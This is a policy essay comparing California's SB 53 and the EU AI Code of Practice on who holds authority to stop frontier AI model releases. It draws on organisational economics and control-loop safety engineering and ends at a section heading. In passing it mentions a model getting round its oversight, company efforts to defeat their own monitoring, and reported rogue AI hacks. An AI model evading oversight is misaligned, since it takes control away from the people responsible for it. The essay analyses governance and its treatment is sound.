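# What California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice reveal about who decides on safety at AI companies

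## Why it matters who decides, and what the new rules add

In 2025 California and the European Union each finished a set of rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's is a statute, SB 53, while the EU's is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under both, a developer must describe in writing how it manages the risk of very severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and the description must address the company's own governance.

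Once a company has trained a powerful model, someone decides whether to release it, test it further or keep it back. That might be the chief executive, a safety committee, the board of directors or, in effect, the team that ran the tests and wrote the recommendation. Who decides matters because safety tests protect people only if someone who takes the results seriously can delay a release.

Outsiders such as regulators and journalists are not in the meetings where companies make safety decisions, so they rely mostly on documents. The new rules produce more documents, but it is less clear that outsiders will learn more from them, because a company can meet a duty to describe its governance with boilerplate that would be equally true of almost any company.

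### Formal and real authority

An organisation chart is a poor guide to who controls a decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the usual explanation. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Formal authority can come from ownership, a contract, a corporate charter or the law, while real authority depends on who knows what. In the paper's everyday example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

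Suppose a committee at an AI company has the right to approve or refuse every release. A testing team spends six weeks on a model and sends the committee a two-page memo that recommends release. The members have an hour and have run no tests, so they approve the release. They do the same after the next two memos. The testing team has been making the decisions, although the committee still holds the formal authority.

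The members need not be lazy or foolish to behave like this. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose value neither of them knows at first. The superior can put in effort and learn the values with probability E, and the subordinate can do the same with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed superior does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse and because the two sides' interests overlap to some extent. Her expected payoff is

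E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is what it costs her to get informed. The first term covers the cases in which her formal authority has some effect. The second covers the cases in which the subordinate really decides, and it grows as E shrinks.

Overload and urgency both lower E. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates also gain real authority when several superiors share the power to intervene and must all agree to use it. Directors who first get involved when they receive the finished annual report usually have to accept it. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's can do better by withholding what he knows, since a well-informed superior might overrule him.

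How often a committee says no reveals less about who really decides than it seems to. In the simplest version of the model, a superior overrules a well-informed subordinate only when she is informed herself and the two disagree. To use invented figures, a committee that informs itself in 20% of cases and disagrees with its staff in 30% of those will overrule them 6% of the time. So will a committee that informs itself in 60% of cases and disagrees in 10% of those. The second committee is three times as attentive, but an outsider who knows only how often each says no can't tell them apart. The outsider also needs to know what information reaches the committee.

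### Controllers and feedback

Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion by studying accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) treats safety as a problem of control, arguing that accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces the limits within which a system is safe. The system can include managers and regulators as well as machinery.

The basic unit of this approach is a loop in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about it. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the controller as having a set of available control actions, a rule for choosing among them, and beliefs about the state of the process, which it updates using feedback. Most real systems have several stacked loops. For example, air traffic control directs a flight crew, which controls the aircraft's automation.

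Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs by starting from the controller's responsibilities. In their example, a flight crew must switch off an automatic braking unit if it malfunctions. The crew has to know when that happens, so the design has to include a fault signal. The same reasoning applies to an AI company. A committee responsible for blocking dangerous models has to know which models are dangerous, so it needs a channel for receiving test results.

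Drawing the loops can expose faults. One person may issue commands without the feedback needed to choose them well, while another gets the feedback but has no power to act on it. Two controllers may be able to give conflicting orders. Even without these faults, "a control structure does not assume obedience", as Leveson and Thomas put it. An arrow on the diagram shows that someone can send an instruction, but not whether anyone will follow it.

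Leveson's example of missing feedback is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Earlier flights had shown that the rings eroded, and engineers had raised concerns about how they would behave in cold weather. Some people knew long before the accident that the second ring was not a real backup, but this information never got into the database at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and the people who decided to launch did not have it. They had the authority to hold the launch but lacked information that would have given them a reason to.

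### Six questions for any disclosure

These two bodies of work yield six questions to put to anything a company publishes about its governance.

1. Who decides? A loop needs a controller, which means a person or body that a reader could identify.
2. What may they decide? This is the control action. Blocking a release is a different power from delaying it, and an adviser has neither.
3. At what trigger? The controller needs a rule for when to act, such as a test result above a stated level.
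4. On what information? This is the feedback, and by Aghion and Tirole's argument it largely settles who has real authority.
5. Who can overrule them? Most controllers answer to another one above.
6. Is there a record of anyone using the power? A right that exists on paper may never have held anything up.

Here are two invented sentences of the kind a company might publish.

> We maintain appropriate governance to oversee the risks of our most advanced models.

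> The Chief Safety Officer may block the release of any model that crosses our threshold for biological weapons, and the chief executive may appeal a block only to the board's safety committee.

The first answers none of the six questions. It would stay true even if the company replaced every person and procedure involved, and a competitor could copy it without changing a word. Leveson and Thomas similarly warn analysts against labelling every arrow in a diagram "Commands" or "Feedback".

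A reader of the second sentence learns four things: who decides, what the officer may do, when, and who can reverse it. Another advantage is that the sentence could prove false. If a model crossed the threshold and the chief executive released it over the officer's objection without going to the committee, an employee or a regulator could point to the breach.

It still leaves out who supplies the officer's information and whether the officer has ever blocked anything. If the product team runs the tests and sends the officer a summary, that team may in practice decide whether any model ever counts as having crossed the threshold. A sentence such as "The officer blocked two releases last year, and the committee lifted one of the blocks" would show readers how the authority has been used.

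### What outsiders had before 2025

Before these rules, outsiders knew only what AI companies chose to publish and what leaked. Companies began publishing voluntary safety frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with four more joining later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve frameworks addressed accountability, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. METR's accountability category includes intentions to set up oversight, so the first figure doesn't show that all twelve companies had oversight in place. At Seoul the companies had also promised to work on "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles and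 responsibilities, according to the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. But the promise was voluntary, and a company could keep it without naming anyone who would decide to halt development or deployment.

For the rest, outsiders depended on the press and on staff who were willing to talk. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back in the job within a week. This showed a clear gap between formal and real authority, and much of what the public learned about it at the time came through journalists. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later quoted in its analysis of an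 AI safety bill. The signatories complained that companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks, and had financial incentives to avoid oversight. They did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change this.

### The two regimes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its fullest duties fall on the "large frontier developer". AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500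 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" on how it manages catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model contributes, in a single incident of a listed kind, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The legislature's stated reason was that the voluntary frameworks were uneven and some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier and tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits by independent assessors. SB 53 requires no such audits, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so the law depends heavily on what the companies themselves write.

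In the EU the binding law is the AI Act. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter offers these providers one way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quoted Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that he said went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound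 by the Act and has to show compliance by other means. Companies publish their California frameworks on their websites, whereas signatories of the Code send theirs to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, and the public may see only a summary.

For the first year the AI Office could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and access to models, require a provider to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and issue fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The European Commission says, however, that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August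 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, who writes as a representative of such providers.

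## What California's SB 53 makes companies publish

The main duties in SB 53 sit in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. Each large frontier developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
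2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework, and judging when a modified model needs a fresh disclosure
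7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, the events that developers have to report to the state
9. setting up internal governance practices so that all of this gets done
10. assessing and managing the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight

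The statute requires companies to describe their "approaches" to all ten items but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company with a weak approach can comply by describing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 staff analysis of the nearly final bill, says the bill prescribed no particular standards and required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never uses outside evaluators could satisfy item 5 by saying so.

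### The two items about decisions

Item 4 comes closest to addressing who can stop a model's release. It requires the company to describe how it reviews test results and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model. But it does not mention who makes that decision or require that a bad result be able to change it. A company whose chief executive skims a one-page summary on launch day would have a review process to describe, as would one whose safety committee has used its power to refuse a release.

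Item 4 covers extensive internal use as well as release, which matters because a developer can use a new model for its own research before any customer has access to it. The statute doesn't define "extensively", so each company decides when its internal use has reached that point.

Item 9 reads in full: "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes." "These processes" are the others on the list, so the item is about whether the company does what it has planned. A compliance team that checks whether staff ran each test would count, and a training course probably would too, though neither needs any say over a release. The Future of Privacy Forum summarises the law as requiring "documentation of governance structures", which is stronger than the statute's wording, because it is hard to document a structure without mentioning parts such as a board committee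 or a safety officer, whereas a company can describe a practice without mentioning either.

The statute addresses the trigger best of the six questions, because item 2 requires thresholds. But the company chooses the thresholds and doesn't have to promise to halt anything when a model crosses one. Items 2, 4 and 5 should lead companies to publish some account of the information decision-makers receive. Nothing in the list requires a company to name who decides, set out their powers, identify who can overrule them or report whether anyone has ever used the power, though a company may volunteer all of this.

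### Reports, revisions and redactions

In addition to the general framework, a developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it deploys the model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a model.

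A record of decisions could appear under the "other steps". If a framework requires a committee to approve each release, the summary of those steps should mention the approval. Without such a rule there is no step to summarise, so a vague framework leads to vague reports. Internal use alone never triggers a transparency report, because "deploy" in the statute means making a model available to a third party.

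Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This could be the most revealing rule in the section. If a revised framework moved the final say over releases from a committee to the chief executive, readers could compare the two versions and read the company's justification. However, the statute sets no standard for a good justification, and on its face it lets a company use the new version for up to 30 days before publishing it.

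A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 has no procedure for the Attorney General to request unredacted copies.

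These safeguards apply only to what a company has written down. When a company redacts a paragraph, readers can see that something is missing and read the reason, but they see no sign of an omission if the framework never mentioned who approves releases.

### Promises that can be broken

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It isn't limited to the required documents, so a blog post or an interview could breach it. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerely believing a careless claim isn't enough.

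The duty to comply with the framework goes further by making a company's own promises legally binding. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its voluntary framework risked embarrassment, but now the state can sue. In the first alleged breach, OpenAI is accused of failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to follow its own framework, makes a statement the law forbids, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

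This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one company publishes the invented sentence above that lets a Chief Safety Officer block releases, and another publishes the one that promises appropriate governance. Both chief executives then overrule their safety staff and release a model. The first company may have to pay a penalty for breaking its framework, but the second hasn't broken its own.

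The incentive may be weaker in practice. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the minimum annual revenue for a "large" developer, so the fine alone is unlikely to affect how companies write their frameworks, though a public lawsuit might. Several companies had published fairly specific frameworks before the law existed, and outsiders would notice if later versions were less specific. The penalty clause also refers to a "compliant document", which would let the Attorney General argue that an empty description does not count as one. But a court would have to settle that argument, because SB 53 gives no agency the power to write rules on how detailed a framework must be.

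### What only the state sees

Much of what SB 53 makes companies write down never reaches the public.

| Material | Who sees it |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework, and reasons for changing it | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report on each deployed model | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know |
| Companies' reports of critical safety incidents | Cal OES, which gives the Legislature and Governor anonymised information each year |
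| Whistleblowers' reports to the state | The Attorney General, who does the same |
| Full risk assessments and unredacted texts | The company |

The internal-use summaries matter most here, because they concern models that outsiders may not know exist. A large frontier developer has to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It must do this every three months unless it gives Cal OES another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists can't obtain them through a records request under that law.

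Cal OES can't do much with the internal-use summaries either. The statute requires it to review companies' incident reports and expressly allows it to pass those on to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but has no matching provisions for the summaries. The yearly anonymised report doesn't have to cover them. The statute also doesn't give Cal OES the power to order a company to restrict a model after reading about it in a summary.

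The statute also leaves the content of these summaries open. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, tried to fill that gap. They concentrate on models that do privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, including models that customers can also use. They propose questions in four categories:

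- On capabilities, a company would report benchmark scores, how its internal models differ from its public ones, and the share of its internal computing that goes to them.
- On usage, it would report which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- On safety mitigations, it would describe its monitoring and how it has tried to defeat that monitoring.
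- On governance, it would list prohibited uses, rules for employees, the model behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, how it updates its practices, and who has access to the models.

They want an update every 90 days or whenever use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. The public would get high-level summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would also get sensitive details.

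Answers to these questions would tell Cal OES far more than the statute guarantees. The planned responses to worrying behaviour would show what triggers a response and what the company would then do. But the governance list covers who may use an internal model, not who approved its use. The access question is meant to gauge insider risk and the concentration of control over powerful systems, and a company could answer it by listing every employee with access without identifying anyone who could have refused approval.

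Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily check such reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because the published frameworks create a written record that regulators can later use against them. That depends on the frameworks being specific enough to contradict. They also suggest that pressure to disclose may discourage companies from examining their own governance closely, since they might have to publish what they find. SB 53 leaves some room for this. Companies must send summaries of the assessments they have made, and item 10 requires them to describe their approach to assessing internal risk, but the statute doesn't specify how often or how thoroughly they must assess it.

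### From the working group to the September amendments

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published its report in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July hearing, quotes the report's case for transparency, which began from the fact that developers know more about their models than anyone else. The group pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It also wanted outsiders to see safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, because these show how developers "justify decisions around model safety".

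The working group argued for third-party assessment as well as transparency, because it thought transparency alone was not enough. A company can only disclose what it knows, and developers understand the risks of such a new technology poorly. Third-party assessment draws on more people, with more varied backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer. The group cited the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harms, and argued that independent scrutiny of that evidence might have led to better policy.

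State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, used the report to expand SB 53. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced that the bill would now require the largest developers to disclose their safety protocols, following the group's "trust, but verify" approach. A week later the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill further. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that companies would be "defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to publish and follow them.

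Several clauses in the July text would have helped an outsider find out who decides. Companies would have had to describe their protocols "in specific detail", including what they would do when a model reached each threshold. In the report on each model, they would have had to explain why they decided to deploy it, how they reached that decision, and the limits of the assessments they relied on. The clause didn't require names, but a company would find it hard to describe how it reached a decision without saying something about who took part.

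From 2030, an independent auditor would also have checked every year whether the company had followed its protocol. The auditor would have tested directly for boilerplate too, by reporting any passage not "stated clearly enough" to determine whether the company had complied.

All of these clauses disappeared on 5 September, when the Assembly adopted a heavily rewritten bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments dropped the audits, simplified the disclosures, narrowed the whistleblower protections and added the good-faith exception. They also moved assessments of internal use from company websites to confidential summaries for Cal OES. Companies no longer had to disclose whether they could promptly shut down their models. The rewrite added two items that were not in the July text, item 4 on reviewing assessments as part of the deployment decision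 and item 9 on internal governance, but removed the account of each actual decision.

The enacted law cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but it raised the maximum for minor violations. In the July text, the $10 million applied only to a repeated violation that was both knowing and dangerous, and a first violation of that kind carried at most $1 million. An unknowing, harmless breach, such as a late document, carried at most $10,000, and a company could avoid that fine the first time by fixing the problem within 30 days. The enacted law has no grace period and sets the same $1 million ceiling for every violation, so the maximum fine for a harmless breach is a hundred times higher than in the July text. This is why trade groups complained of a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error".

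It is unclear who asked for each cut. At a hearing on 11 September, Wiener said he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders "including the administration", and a representative of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also described negotiations with the governor's office, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that they appreciated the change to the level of detail in the frameworks. When a reporter later pressed for specifics, Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations involved, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The article lists the right to redact trade secrets among the late concessions, but the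 July text already had it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 the next day, eight days after the rewrite.

### The case for flexibility

Supporters regard the loose wording as a strength. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) and twelve co-authors argue that because AI changes so fast, early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check what they say. They count the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. Some of the writers are close to their subject.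 Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at Cal OES.

Anthropic supported the bill for related reasons. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that without a legal minimum, labs would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Wiener defended the bill to his colleagues as "very light touch" but impactful. The trade groups still thought it went too far. They called quarterly reports to Cal OES unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them.

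Critics reply that SB 53 still relies on trusting companies but drops most of the verification. In July, when the audits were still in the bill, the committee's staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that if SB 53 were California's only AI safety law, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

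The argument from uncertainty is much stronger for technical matters than for governance. Nobody knows which tests will still be informative in two years, so a statute that fixed them would become outdated. But whether a safety officer can block a release doesn't depend on unsettled science, and a company that reorganised could publish the change under the 30-day rule. A requirement to name the role that gives final approval would leave every company free to choose its own structure. A job title also seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret or security weakness.

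California's government has moved towards the critics' position. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the order followed a series of AI incidents, including an OpenAI hack that SB 53 did not cover. Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

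A state report followed on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are proposals so far, but the shutdown power would be a real change from SB 53, under which only the company has the formal authority to stop a model and the state can only penalise it afterwards.

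### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws built around safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with required independent audits and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with language taken almost entirely from SB 53. The bill's sponsors resisted and kept some stronger provisions, the San Francisco Public Press reported. From 1 January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*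 (2026). Charnock and colleagues note that New York, like California, requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and keeps them confidential.

Illinois restored the independent audit requirement that California had removed. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and large frontier developers will need an audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law with such a requirement. An auditor who can read minutes and approval records could establish who approved a release, which no published framework can prove, but the public might not learn what the auditor found.

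Federal law could still displace all three. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he called a patchwork of state regimes. It directed the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on the courts and Congress. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and Cal OES may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's. In November 2026 the Governor of California was still contrasting the state's plans with a voluntary approach in Washington, and New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

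## How the EU Code of Practice assigns responsibility for risk

SB 53 covers internal governance in a ten-word item, while the EU's Code of Practice devotes one of the ten commitments in its safety and security chapter to the subject (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Under Commitment 8, a signatory must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company, give those people adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions.

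### Four responsibilities, five levels

Measure 8.1 divides the work of managing systemic risk into four responsibilities:

- Oversight means overseeing the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including those processes and the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring means helping with the processes and keeping watch on them.
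- Assurance means telling the company's supervisors whether the processes are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

The company allocates these responsibilities across five levels. The top two are the supervisory and executive functions of the "management body", the Code's term for a company's top organ, which is abstract because company law differs between countries. A large German company has one board to run it and another to supervise it, while an American company usually has a single board supervising executives, most of whom don't sit on it. The Code's examples of people in the executive function include a head of research and a chief risk officer, so the term evidently covers senior executives as well as directors. Another "suitable independent body", such as a council, can take the supervisory role instead. The Code's glossary defines independence for outside evaluators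 but not for these bodies.

The operational teams come below the management body, followed by internal assurance providers, such as an audit department, and external ones, such as third-party auditors. The Code includes both kinds of assurance provider only "if available".

Four responsibilities at five levels make a grid of 20 cells. Measure 8.1 also describes a model arrangement, which would typically fill the grid like this:

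| Level | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisory function, or another independent body | Risk or audit committee | – | – | – |
| Executive function | – | Heads of research and product | Chief risk officer or similar | – |
| Operational teams | – | Managers of particular research areas or products | – | – |
| Internal assurance | – | – | – | Head of internal audit |
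| External assurance | – | – | – | Outside auditors, where appropriate |

Fourteen cells stay empty, and a company doesn't have to fill them. The Code calls for an allocation that suits the company's structure. If every team shared every responsibility, it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for a failure.

### The three lines model

The grid closely follows the "three lines" model of corporate risk management, although Commitment 8 doesn't mention it. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, set out the model in a 2013 position paper and revised it in 2020. The first line is the people who run the business and take risks in doing so. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and check on the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. In the Code's terms, the business managers own the risk,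 the specialists support and monitor, the auditors provide assurance and the board oversees.

The model addresses a conflict of interest. An executive whose success depends on launching products is badly placed to judge whether they are safe, so someone else should check. The people who check may grow too close to the business, so an auditor examines their work.

Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the "three lines of defence" model had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge front-line staff effectively. A bank could have adopted the model on paper and still ignored its risk officers.

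### Keeping the risk monitor out of research and product

A company that adopts the whole model arrangement is presumed to have met Measure 8.1. The most demanding condition concerns the executive who supports and monitors risk management, a role that includes conducting risk assessments. This person "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. The executives who run those activities should own the risk. They are the people who can change the models, and they pass parts of the responsibility down to their managers.

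This condition bars the head of research from certifying the safety of her own models. It also requires the monitor to be senior, so a safety lead three layers below the head of research would not qualify.

A company that doesn't meet this condition loses the presumption, but it can still argue that it has defined responsibilities clearly in some other way. The condition covers what the risk executive is responsible for, but not whom she reports to. She and the head of product may both report to a chief executive who wants to launch, and Measure 8.1 has no rule on who appoints the risk executive, sets her pay or can dismiss her. For small and mid-sized companies, the condition is only that one executive has the monitoring task, and the Code doesn't repeat the ban on that executive also running research or product.

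Separating the roles leaves the monitor freer to object, but it may also make it harder for her to learn about problems she should object to. Researchers know their AI model best. Like the secretive subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, they may confide less in a risk officer who could delay the launch than in a head of research who wants it to go ahead.

Measure 8.2 partly addresses this problem. The management body must oversee how resources are allocated to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1, and those resources must be appropriate to the risks. They include staff, money, computing power, and "access to information and knowledge", which is the feedback that Leveson and Thomas say every controller needs. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. Computing power matters because testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of it, and the research and product teams want the same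 chips. If a risk officer has to ask the head of research for computing time, she depends on someone she is supposed to check.

The measure sets no minimum for any of these resources. A company could write that its management body oversees the allocation of appropriate resources, but that almost repeats the Code, so an outsider would learn nothing from it. A reader would learn more from even one number, such as the size of the risk officer's staff, and could compare it with the following year's.

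### Who wins a disagreement

Companies can use boilerplate to describe how they assign responsibility for risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample document for a hypothetical developer, and its section on risk responsibility has a heading for each of the three parts of Commitment 8. A real company could copy much of the document, even though it contains no facts about any real company's governance.

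If a company enters a specific role in every cell that applies to it, the grid shows who oversees, owns, monitors and audits risk. This only partly answers the question of who decides, because approving a release isn't one of the four responsibilities.

Commitment 4 of the Code sets the rule for releases. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and explain how it uses them to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate a model's capabilities. Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures, which can mean holding the model back, restricting it, or withdrawing one already on the market. This is much firmer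 than SB 53, which doesn't require companies to promise to halt anything.

Commitment 4 therefore answers two of the six questions well, namely what the company may do and what triggers that action. However, it places its duties on the company as a whole and doesn't specify which person or body makes the determination. Commitment 8 assigns responsibilities to people but doesn't mention the power to stop a model.

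A risk officer might think that a new model has crossed a risk tier for cyberattacks and that its safeguards are too weak, while the head of product thinks the safeguards are good enough and wants to launch. Both could use the Code to argue that the decision is theirs. The glossary includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable in "systemic risk assessment". The head of product, as an owner of the risk, manages the assessment process, but the risk officer's role includes conducting risk assessments.

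No other entry in the grid resolves the dispute. The board's risk committee oversees the company's processes, but Commitment 8 doesn't require anyone to bring a dispute to the committee. The auditor's opinion on whether the processes are adequate may come long after Thursday. The chief executive would probably decide, and a company could complete the grid without saying so.

A company could settle who can overrule whom by adding one sentence saying that if the two executives disagree, the model won't be released until the risk committee decides. The Code doesn't require this.

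The grid also doesn't show what information reaches each person. Measure 8.2 gives the risk officer a claim to information, but a reader can't tell whether she sees raw test results or a two-page summary. The grid doesn't record whether she has ever stopped anything either. An outsider would have to check the company's reports on particular models to find out.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

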